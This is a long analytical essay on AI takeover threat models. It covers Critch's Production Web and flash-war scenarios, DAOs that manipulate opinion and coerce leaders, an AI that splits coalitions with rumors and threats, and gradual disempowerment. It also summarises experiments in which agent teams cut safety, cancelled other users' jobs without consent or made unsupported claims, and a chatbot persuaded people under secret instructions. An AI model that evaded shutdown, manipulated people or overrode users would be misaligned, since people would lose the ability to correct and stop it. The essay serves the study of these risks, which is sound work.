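Critch calls what the three versions have in common a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to reach the same outcome no matter who carries out each step. One example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group.

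In the Production Web, competition keeps the process going. Fast producers take business from slow ones, and it makes little difference whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. If a government shuts down one dangerous company, a rival can take over its customers. Critch therefore wants to give all the AI systems strong preferences against pushing humans aside, and to reduce the pressure to compete by finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. He thinks both kinds of remedy are arguably necessary. Some processes that continue when the people in them change are useful, such as the safety routines of well-run organizations in dangerous industries.

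A process can be robust in this sense and still be stoppable. The walkers would stop at once if they all changed their minds, and competition would end if every owner agreed to end it. But competition would lead companies to build the factories and defenses, and people to depend on them. Those results make the web prepotent, and they would remain even if everyone stopped competing.

One reviewer had made everyone they mentored study the post, but doubted that companies adopt the most efficient methods as readily as it assumes. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. Such delays would give people more time to act before the web became unstoppable. Another reviewer called the post a distraction because they thought the biggest dangers come from AI agents with their own aims.

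### Faster versions

Critch also tells stories in which events move too fast for people to respond. In the "flash war", two countries build AI systems to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. The result is the same whether retaliation is automatic or human crews have orders to retaliate when the system reports an attack. Until the malfunction, a united humanity could dismantle both systems, so they become prepotent, if at all, only once the weapons have been launched.

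Version 1d of the Production Web begins when a company releases a digital currency and free software for automated bargaining. Developers use the software to create decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), programs that arrange business deals and take a share of the profits. By day 60 there are dozens of them, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. Some run anonymous news sites that make people think well of DAOs. One builds free solar-powered houses, and many homeowners get free cars and yachts so they won't demand regulation when house prices fall.

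Early in the second year, a DAO persuades every nuclear power to give up its weapons, after armed drones visit some of the leaders. Three DAOs then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. With unlimited resources, one factory would become about 60 million within ten days (6<sup>10</sup>), so the supply of raw materials would soon limit growth.

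This version clearly meets both conditions. The three DAOs divide up the planet instead of fighting, so none has a decisive strategic advantage, although humans can't stop any of them. But 1d is a poor example of prepotence without intent, because programs that manage public opinion and send drones to visit presidents behave much like agents with a plan to take over.

### Would a company act against its own shareholders?

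Christiano and Critch argued about these stories at length in the comments under the post. Christiano asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would harm them. He argued that it would automate its work, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but would use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. If oxygen were running out, they would want oxygen, and an aligned chief executive program would put as much effort into securing it as into building factories, and would explain the situation to the board. Christiano concluded that the companies in the story have an ordinary alignment problem, in which single systems fail to do what their owners want. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, had the same objection.

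Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that a number very close to 1 is not the same as 1. For example, if each of a million decisions preserved 99.99 percent of what the owner wanted and the losses compounded, almost nothing would be left, since 0.9999<sup>1,000,000</sup> is about 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. This assumes that nobody corrects the errors.

In Critch's account, the board at first makes corrections in regular meetings with the automated chief executive. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to carry on without them. The software may warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well. Every board would like the others to slow down too, but they never reach a deal, and antitrust law may make one harder. Critch sees this as a failure of bargaining between companies. Christiano sees a central example of misalignment in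 a system that keeps its owner content from day to day while drifting from what the owner really wants.

#### How much would it cost to look after people?

Christiano also argued that competition would barely punish owners who spent some of their money on human needs. Suppose most of the world reinvests 99 percent of its income while one group reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on living well. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, then by the time everyone else is 10,000 times richer, this group is

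10,000<sup>0.95/0.99</sup> ≈ 6,900

times richer. Its share of the world's wealth has fallen by about a third. Christiano's own rough estimate was a half, but in either case the decline is slow, and keeping people alive should cost far less than 5 percent of such a large economy.

Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run but expected the damage to come early. Suppose two rival cultures both want to preserve human values. A business subculture that cares only about power and growth develops in one of them, too gradually to alarm its leaders, and makes that culture more productive. The other culture then copies it to keep up. Soon both contain powerful industries that operate without regard for people.

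Christiano did not see why firms that valued growth for its own sake would beat firms that invested just as heavily for human flourishing. He also did not see why growth-minded firms in China and the United States would cooperate better than the two countries did. He argued that a firm that gave its methods to foreign competitors would lose to one that sold them. Critch answered that highly automated companies might negotiate well enough to find deals that benefited both sides, but the two did not reach agreement.

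#### What the argument means for prepotence

Christiano's question bears directly on the unstoppability condition. If every company would stop when its shareholders told it to, a united humanity could stop the whole economy by having all the shareholders give the order at once. No board would fear falling behind, because its rivals would be stopping too. A failure to bargain is therefore not enough to make an economy prepotent. Some companies would have to disobey their owners, or people would have to depend on the companies to survive, or the damage would have to be irreversible by the time anyone gave the order.

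Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarized the post for a newsletter, thought the story would not be very plausible unless people failed both to align individual systems and to coordinate. Critch agreed. The failure to coordinate might lead competing companies to hand over control before their software was ready, and the failure to align that software would then prevent them from taking control back.

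### Could governments or markets prevent it?

Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, argued in the same discussion that a few governments could prevent these disasters. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China made up about two-fifths of the world economy. Governments like these regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest enough to warn them that everyone, including them, was about to die, Shulman thought they would probably force companies to slow down.

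In 2021 Critch personally estimated at least a 10 percent chance that a race to the bottom between cultures would end in human extinction this century, and at most about a 3 percent chance of a world takeover by a single power. Critch said both estimates had fallen over the previous three years as computer scientists became more willing to discuss such dangers.

Critch has another reason for focusing on groups of AI systems. Companies want their products to do what customers ask, so they have a strong incentive to solve single/single alignment. Nobody has the same incentive to solve problems that arise between organizations. Critch's example in the Future of Life Institute interview was a huge medical bill that arrives because someone didn't fill in a form. The patient, the doctor's office and others could all have prevented it, so nobody has the job of making sure it doesn't happen again.

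Shah was less worried about these shared problems because governments, regulators and national security agencies already work on them, especially on any that could plausibly cause extinction. He estimated a 10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from badly aligned AI if people concerned about the long-term future made no extra effort to prevent it. He thought risks from interactions between systems might be about as important, but he disagreed with Critch that they were far more likely to cause extinction.

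Krueger disagreed with Critch, his co-author, and argued that economic incentives would not get single/single alignment solved well enough or soon enough. He also disagreed with Shah, pointing out that the same institutions were failing to deal with climate change and asking what would happen to those institutions if everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow.

Shah accepted that climate change counted against his view, though he probably gave it less weight than Krueger did. He said that American institutions still supplied water and electricity, taught children to read and avoided nuclear war. But he also said that nearly all his reasons for optimism depended on there being no jump as sudden as the one in Krueger's thought experiment. He and Krueger therefore disagree partly about speed. Regulators might catch the slow versions of the Production Web but act far too late to stop version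 1d.

If Krueger is right about markets, the Production Web is a more plausible example of prepotence. Companies would then have to put badly aligned software in charge to compete, and some of that software might keep running even if every shareholder told it to stop.

### Experiments on groups of AI agents

Several experiments from 2026 compared groups of AI agents with single agents. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 12 tasks in two practical settings. They found that teams behaved less ethically than single agents, even though the teams were made up of models trained to behave ethically.

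Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating only the 27 needed to reach 95 percent, at $4,000 each, and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

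Teams of a manager and eight programmers gave up more of it than an agent working alone. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the lone agent's. With the older Claude Opus 4.1, the gap was about 5 points. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, 3 points. How a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave, and more capable models do not reliably do better.

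Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Nine agents on each team could have tested the finished program, yet a team was less likely than a lone agent to test it, notice the harm and try to fix it. The lone agent's 24-point advantage on this task shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviors. The explanation fitted the news task less well. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, but teams were usually almost as safe as a lone agent if the manager wrote a safety specification and one agent had authority to fix problems anywhere in the program.

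Something similar happens in the Production Web, where every company does its own job and nobody is responsible for the total effect on the planet. But these teams differ greatly from an economy. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, shared a goal and worked for one client, which makes this single/multi delegation. An economy has no manager who can appoint a head of safety. A world government or a treaty between states might create such a post, but in version 1c competition between countries defeats regulation.

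#### Agents that work for different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a setting closer to an economy, in which each user had a separate agent. It compared teams of these agents (multi/multi delegation) with a single coordinator that served everyone (multi/single delegation). The agents had to share something scarce, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or time to test and merge code before a deadline. Agents in the teams could message one another. The table gives the results for two models as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

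| Shared resource | Claude Opus 5: coordinator | Claude Opus 5: team | Claude Sonnet 5: coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Time to merge code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In a fourth setting, group meals and trips, the coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Agents often undid one another's changes. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, agents made claims about people without evidence.

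Larger teams tended to stall. When 4 agents shared the computing budget, 66 percent of Sonnet 5 agents acted at all, but with 16 agents only 10 percent did. GPT and Qwen agents were more aggressive, canceling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with such interference usually had better results for the group, so a company that judged its agents only by total output might end up choosing the aggressive ones.

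Paliskara and colleagues fixed many of these failures. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, well above the coordinator's. Adding an agent as team leader improved results with the computing budget at every team size. But they point out that systems that arise on their own may not have a leader.

Making the agents alike does not necessarily help either. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents could complete eight jobs only by sending at least six requests to one machine and at least two to another. With one model, when all the agents in a group received the same number in their instructions, 17 of the 24 groups sent every request to the same machine and finished only six jobs. The other seven did worse. When each agent in a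 group received a different number, nine groups finished all eight jobs. If most companies ran on copies of one model, they might make the same mistake at the same time.

#### How far these groups are from an economy

None of the agents in these studies could keep what they earned, buy equipment or go bankrupt, and every test had an end, so the studies can't show whether competition would favor companies that ignore human needs. They also don't measure whether people could stop the agents, since the researchers could end a run at any time.

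The results give Critch some support, because agents that served different people often failed to reach arrangements that would have been better for the group. But the same failures make the Production Web less plausible. Its companies have to run mines, factories and power stations for years without human help, and agents that stall when 16 of them share a budget could not do that. The companies would have to trade with one another much better than these agents did and still fail to agree to keep people alive. Critch thinks this is possible because production is a simple goal to bargain over, while human values are complicated and hard to express. An experiment to test this would have to let agents bargain over both and check whether they agree on production but neglect human values.

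## AI that people could stop if they agreed, but do not

A dangerous technology may be easy to switch off and still keep running because people can't agree to stop it. Critch and Krueger do not call such a technology prepotent, because their test is whether humanity could stop it if everyone agreed to. Billions of people almost never agree, so in practice they could fail to stop an AI long before it became prepotent.

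Critch gives climate change and electricity as examples of things humanity could still stop. People keep using electricity because hardly anyone wants to give it up. Many people do want to stop climate change, but countries keep burning fossil fuels because each one benefits from its own emissions and shares the damage with everyone else. Critch and Krueger see a similar pattern in AI development, where each group has reasons to keep working on its own product even if some of its members realize that the combined result could be a disaster.

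In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch explained why the ability to stop something matters even when people aren't using it. As long as humanity controls the conditions it lives in, it can gradually correct its mistakes. Campaigns, elections and treaties can still help against climate change because they bring people closer to agreement, and agreement would be enough to stop it. Against a prepotent AI, they could at best help people steer the AI. The assumption of unanimity therefore puts the threshold at the point where politics can no longer solve the problem.

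ARCHES discusses failures to agree only as conditions that make someone more likely to deploy an unsurvivable AI. For example, people might learn to ignore warnings about extinction after repeated false alarms. The subject could become tied to political parties, as climate change has. Researchers might keep findings to themselves because publishing them seemed dangerous, and the public might dismiss the topic as science fiction. The same conditions could keep people from stopping an AI that was not prepotent, and ARCHES has no name for that danger.

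### Extinction that people could have prevented

The closest concept in ARCHES is "extinctive" AI, which leads to human extinction although people could have prevented it at every step. Critch and Krueger describe such an extinction as "somehow willful", which is an odd description of a failure to agree, because everyone might want to live and still die if nobody would act until the others did.

Critch and Krueger also place extinctive AI inside the category of prepotent AI. People can't stop what an extinctive AI does to the Earth, but they could save themselves in some other way, perhaps by steering the change or building shelters. The category therefore excludes an AI that people could have switched off. Suppose automated factories slowly poison the world's water for sixty years while governments argue about who should close theirs first. As long as the off switches work, the factories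 are neither prepotent nor unsurvivable, and if extinctive AI must be prepotent, they are not extinctive either.

ARCHES sets extinctive AI aside because Critch and Krueger expect prepotent AI to be unsurvivable by default, which would leave few cases in between. They suggest that readers who care about the distinction take "human extinction" to mean involuntary extinction in some places. Their expectation about prepotent AI is a fair reason to ignore the gap between prepotent and unsurvivable AI, but it doesn't apply to the factories, which people could have stopped.

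A better reason to set the category aside may be that hardly anything would stay in it until extinction. Suppose people gradually stop having children because they prefer the company of AI. For decades they could change their minds, but once the youngest people are too old to have children, they may have no way to prevent extinction. The factories would probably lead to the same result, because the population would eventually be too small and sick to close them and clean the water. In both cases the AI eventually becomes unsurvivable. Critch and Krueger's categories would then be correct, but long after the last good opportunity to act.

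### An AI that keeps people from agreeing

An AI might also cause the disagreement that keeps people from stopping it, if it had what ARCHES calls social acumen, the power to manipulate whole nations. ARCHES cites the Holocaust as evidence that this is possible in principle, and attributes it in large part to Hitler's words at a time of geopolitical unrest. Hitler also had a party, a police force and an army, so the example shows only that words can help someone gain power over a nation.

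In a more detailed version that Critch described to the Future of Life Institute, an AI wins public office by giving convincing speeches. It then arranges deals between nations that make it hard for anyone to oppose its plans. Everybody wants the AI to stop, but whenever people try to organize against it, it spreads rumors, makes threats or offers somebody a better deal, so they never stay united long enough to stop it.

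Critch counts this AI as prepotent, but it isn't on a strict reading of the definition, because it survives only by preventing people from agreeing to stop it. If everyone agreed, they could presumably cancel the deals, remove it from office and cut its power.

On a looser reading, people can agree on what should happen and still be unable to act together. ARCHES supposes only that everyone agrees the change "should be reversed or stopped", not that they trust one another, have settled on a plan or will still agree next week. If the AI can break up every attempt to carry out their decision, they lack the ability to stop it, just as they would if it had missiles.

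The looser reading seems better because it fits both the wording and Critch's example, but it needs a limit. If every failure to cooperate counted as an inability to stop something, climate change would count as unstoppable too. One sensible limit would be to count only the failures that the AI itself causes.

People are also less likely to stop an AI if doing so requires them to cooperate for longer. Suppose a coalition against an AI has a 10 percent chance of breaking up each year. If shutting the AI down takes a day, the coalition will almost certainly last long enough. If people depend on the AI and need 20 years to replace it, the coalition has only about a 12 percent chance of lasting (0.9<sup>20</sup>). An AI's ability to persuade people is therefore most dangerous when they also rely on it.

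### Experiments on AI persuasion

Nobody has tested whether an AI can break up coalitions, but several large experiments have measured how well AI persuades individuals. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three of them, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with statements on political issues before and after talking with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by nearly 12 percentage points compared with a control group.

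Making models bigger increased their persuasiveness less than training them differently. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with an older version of GPT-4o. A group could therefore have a persuasive model without having a leading one.

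Tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion by less than a point. Instructing models to provide facts and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than just telling them to persuade. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in experiments covering 18,978 text conversations. The persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and canvassers who worked for a British fundraising firm.

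| Persuader | Average change in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human. The advantage seems to come from how much information AI can produce. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Listeners mostly could not tell which claims were false.

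Among the people the researchers could reach again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

AI can also change what people do. In the last of these experiments, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with AI gave about 15 pence more, on average, than those who had talked with canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* also studied political actions, with samples of 8,000 and 9,950 people in the UK. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, earlier work found that conversations full of information, which are best at changing opinions, are less effective at getting people to act politically.

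#### Persuasion in everyday use

All these participants had signed up for a conversation with someone who would try to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot and gave it to 3,160 registered voters in three US states. For eight weeks, some participants had a version with secret instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had an ordinary version and then one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

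The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a referendum on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The chatbot rarely had an opportunity to make its case. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. But this doesn't fully explain the result, because people who gave the chatbot more opportunities were no more persuaded. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is much less persuasive than a long argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

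Warning people beforehand may also help them protect themselves. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which a short general warning helped the participants who read it before a model tried to change their minds. Refusals by the models are a less promising defense. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the chatbots agreed to the persuasion task in every conversation.

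#### From changing minds to preventing agreement

Critch's AI has an easier task than these chatbots in one respect, because it may need to persuade only one government. If ten governments must all act together to stop it, and it has a 7 percent chance of talking each one out of taking part, the chance that all ten take part is about 48 percent (0.93<sup>10</sup>). In practice, a few powerful governments might be able to stop it without the others, which would make its task harder.

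In other respects, Critch's AI would have a much harder task. Most of the attitudes in these experiments were about ordinary policies, and people might be harder to talk out of stopping something that threatens their lives. The AI would also face opponents, some with persuasive AI of their own. None of the experiments allowed threats or bribes, or had an AI work against a group of people trying to organize.

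Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides of a dispute can use the best AI, power may pass to the companies that supply it, because they decide which positions their models will generate arguments for. If the dispute were about whether to shut AI down, those companies would have an obvious interest in the outcome. Their human owners could then use persuasion to keep people from stopping AI, even if no AI were pursuing a plan of its own.

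### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control without anyone trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could slowly remove human influence over the economy, culture and governments just by being a better or cheaper substitute for people. Krueger, a co-author, had helped define prepotence five years earlier. The argument extends the concern behind Critch's Production Web to the institutions that people might expect to restrain it.

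Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why large institutions serve people. One reason is deliberate pressure, such as voting and boycotts. They think a more important reason may be that institutions can't function without people. About 60 percent of US economic output pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of that output. If AI did nearly all the work, people would earn much less, and companies would have less reason to make what people need.

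Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens tend to be less answerable to them, and the same might be true of a state that lived on taxes from AI companies. Such a state could also automate its police and army. Rulers now have to take into account that human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd.

Culture has a similar safeguard, because a belief that ruins the people who hold it usually dies out with them. If AI systems could keep spreading the belief, it could do far more damage.

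#### Why people might not stop it

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed and tried to respond, each institution they might use to protect themselves would be under the same pressure. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profits on lobbying and advertising. If the government supports people who have lost their jobs, they become dependent on a state that no longer needs them. A country that refuses to automate may fall behind one that doesn't.

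The process could go far while life seemed to improve. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer but their share of wealth and influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues compare people who can't understand or influence the economy that feeds them to cattle on an industrial farm.

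Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually give up control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Critch's 2021 estimate for a similar scenario was at least 10 percent. Both are personal judgments, but Critch had apparently become more worried.

#### When would it become prepotent?

For most of this process, the AI would probably not be prepotent. Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible", but most of the forces they describe keep people from acting together, as competition does in the early stages of the Production Web.

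The process would cross the threshold once people could no longer stop it even if they agreed to. Automated armies might stop obeying any human, or the systems might become so complicated that nobody knew how to shut them down. People might also come to depend on AI so completely that they couldn't survive without it. Any of these could happen somewhere between relative and absolute disempowerment, probably without a single event that anyone would recognize as crossing the threshold.

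Kulveit and colleagues consider the permanent loss of human influence an existential catastrophe, even if people survive. By that standard, the catastrophe could be well under way before the AI became prepotent. People who have lost most of their influence will also find it harder to prevent extinction later.

#### Would people really put up with it?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out most of what societies do. He says they include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow AI down, such as protest movements and political conflict. They also neglect how people interpret events. A rumor that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Expectations about AI could have equally large effects before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls a sudden social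 break of this kind a "social singularity".

Jedlička is right that people would probably resist a slide toward powerlessness, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They argue that an automated state could predict and suppress unrest. Their argument is more convincing for the late stages than for the early ones, when the state still needs human police and taxpayers. But resistance might not help, because conflict over AI could divide people so badly that they could no longer act together.

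Other critics doubt that governments will stop needing people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence wouldn't necessarily lead to a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If governments still need human officials, they can refuse orders, and an important part of the disempowerment argument fails.

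Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene. They recommend measuring human influence, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and limiting what AI may own or decide. They expect such limits to be mostly temporary, because the more money a limit costs, the more reason companies have to get around it. They say nobody has a plausible concrete plan for stopping the process altogether.

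### Is the AI of late 2026 prepotent?

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users in total. Investment is also growing quickly. According to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, published by Fortune in October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion in combined capital spending that year. Not all of that is for AI, and the total is less than 1 percent of the world economy.

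By these figures AI is a major technology, but it has not yet changed the Earth nearly as much as farming, cities and industry have. This doesn't quite settle whether current AI meets the impact condition, because current models may help build successors that transform the planet, and ARCHES leaves open whether the successors' effects would count as part of the current models' impact.

People also disagree about how soon AI could have such an impact. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI will be transformative, but they expect the pace of human and organizational change to limit its effects more than the pace of technical progress does. A hospital or ministry can't reorganize itself every time a company releases a better model. They reject the view that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. They see existing institutions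 as an important source of stability, but one that needs serious reform. They also call resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm, the most neglected defense against AI risks.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity, that will change society slowly. If they are right, people will have more time before AI meets the impact condition. But slow adoption can still end in deep dependence. Electricity took decades to spread, and giving it up now would be extremely hard. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about the speed of change and doesn't show that people will remain able to reverse it.

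For now, people can stop much of AI. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models. Within hours, the company had disabled them for every customer. One government and one company did this without needing the agreement of all humanity.

Models that people have downloaded would take longer to remove, but they still need chips and electricity that people supply. A shutdown would not threaten human survival either. Businesses would lose a lot of money and many people would have to relearn parts of their jobs, but people managed without chatbots a few years ago. AI in late 2026 therefore does not meet the unstoppability condition, even if AI counts as stoppable only when humanity would survive the shutdown.

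### Does the threshold come too late?

The Anthropic case shows that people can stop AI, but not that they will. Let *t*<sub>A</sub> be the time when people would actually agree to stop an AI, and let *t*<sub>P</sub>, as before, be the time when it becomes prepotent. They stop the AI only if *t*<sub>A</sub> comes before *t*<sub>P</sub>, because their agreement is useless once it is prepotent. Until *t*<sub>P</sub>, the AI counts as stoppable, even if everyone can see that agreement will take another thirty years. A government that waited for prepotence before acting would therefore always act too late to stop the AI.

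One solution would be a weaker test that counts an AI as unstoppable if people are very unlikely to stop it, but electricity and farming would then count too, because people want to keep them. A warning that applies equally to those technologies and to an AI that will kill us isn't much use.

Another test would count a technology only if most people want to stop it but can't manage to. The table applies all three tests to four cases.

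| Case | Could people stop it if they all agreed? | Will they probably leave it running? | Do most people want to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes | Yes | No |
| An AI that breaks up every coalition against it | Yes on the strict reading, no on the looser one | Yes | Yes |
| An AI that persuades people they are better off with it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradual disempowerment while people are getting richer | Yes | Yes, if Kulveit and colleagues are right | Perhaps not |

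Asking what people want distinguishes electricity from the AI that breaks up coalitions, but not from the AI that makes people content. The answers are the same for electricity and the AI that makes people content, although electricity is useful and that AI might be leading its users to extinction. Telling them apart requires a judgment about what each technology will lead to, which no test of whether people can or will stop it provides.

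That is a good reason to keep the strict definition of prepotence rather than stretch it to cover every danger. It marks a real change in what people can do, and it doesn't require anyone to predict how billions of people will behave. But people also need an earlier warning. They could track the smallest group that could stop an AI and how long that group would need. For the models that Anthropic disabled, one company needed a few hours. If stopping an AI took every major government ten years, the AI would still not be prepotent, but the governments would have to start a decade before *t*<sub>P</sub>, and they would need additional time to agree to do so.

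## A protective AI that humanity cannot switch off

A prepotent AI might look after people well. Critch gave the Future of Life Institute the example of an AI that builds infrastructure all over the world to take care of everyone's health and education, perhaps forever. Such an AI would be prepotent because nobody could stop it, but it would not be unsurvivable, because humanity would survive.

If a protective AI that humanity cannot switch off is possible, prepotence does not guarantee disaster. Critch still opposes building one, partly because he expects that almost any prepotent AI people could make would kill them, and partly because being unable to stop the AI might be harmful even if it worked as intended.

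### The human fragility argument

Critch and Krueger call their main reason for expecting disaster the Human Fragility Argument. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. People can survive only if many physical conditions, such as temperature, air pressure and the supply of oxygen, stay within narrow ranges.
2. Most possible states of the Earth would put at least one of these conditions out of range.
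3. A prepotent AI would change the Earth on a global scale, and people could not stop or reverse the change.
4. Therefore, a prepotent AI that nobody had tried to make safe would probably leave the Earth in a state that people could not survive.

In the interview, Critch compared the conditions to knobs. He said humans would die if you turned up almost any chemical element on Earth far enough. The change could also be slow. Machines that warmed the Earth by a tenth of a degree a year would cause no emergency at first, but after three centuries the planet would be 30 degrees hotter.

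Critch and Krueger accept that any particular route to extinction is unlikely. The danger comes from the number of routes, which a toy calculation can illustrate. Suppose survival depends on 20 conditions, and each has a 95 percent chance of staying in range after someone deploys a prepotent AI. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all 20 hold is

0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 36%.

If each condition has a 99 percent chance of being met, people's chance of survival rises to 82 percent. For that chance to reach 99 percent, each condition would need a chance of about 99.95 percent.

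These results depend heavily on independence. The table shows what happens if the conditions are related in other ways.

| How the 20 conditions are related | Chance that all hold, at 95% each | Chance that all hold, at 99% each |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36% | 82% |
| All hold or all fail together | 95% | 99% |
| No two ever fail together | 0% | 80% |

Real conditions depend on one another, because a change in temperature also affects water and food. They could also all depend on whether the AI protects them. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that the AI reliably protects all 20 conditions and a 25 percent chance that it ignores them, leaving each with only an 80 percent chance of holding. Each condition still has a 95 percent chance overall, but the chance that all of them hold is now about 75 percent, compared with 36 percent if they were independent. The number of conditions hardly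 matters, because nearly all of that 75 percent comes from the case in which the AI protects them.

### Would an AI change the Earth at random?

According to Critch and Krueger, humanity's chance of surviving a prepotent AI depends on the distribution from which the AI would be drawn, which in turn depends on how much effort people put into safety. Most states of the Earth would kill us, but we can't predict what a prepotent AI would do from that alone, because nobody will pick one at random.

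Rohin Shah, who reviewed ARCHES in the *Alignment Newsletter*, replied that a capable AI could easily preserve humans if it aimed to, just as people could preserve the habitats of deer. The comparison is apt because humanity is more or less prepotent relative to deer. We have transformed the places where they live, and they cannot stop us. Deer have survived, but many other species have died out, often because people wanted their land and gave them no thought. Shah's reply therefore shows that an AI's power would not be the obstacle to our survival, but somebody would still have to give it the right aim.

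*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, attributes to three speakers the view that even an AI that was indifferent to humanity or curious about it might leave it alone or preserve it. Curiosity might help, though people also experiment on animals that interest them. Indifference is much less reassuring, because an AI indifferent to humanity would have no reason to keep the air breathable.

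*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* is more pessimistic than ARCHES. It argues that optimization drives a civilization toward states that are in tension with its long-term survival, not just unrelated to it. One example, from Critch's interview, is that machines might cool the Earth by 30 degrees because supercomputers would run faster in the cold. If such conflicts are common, an AI that pursued its own goals efficiently could be more dangerous than one that changed the planet at random.

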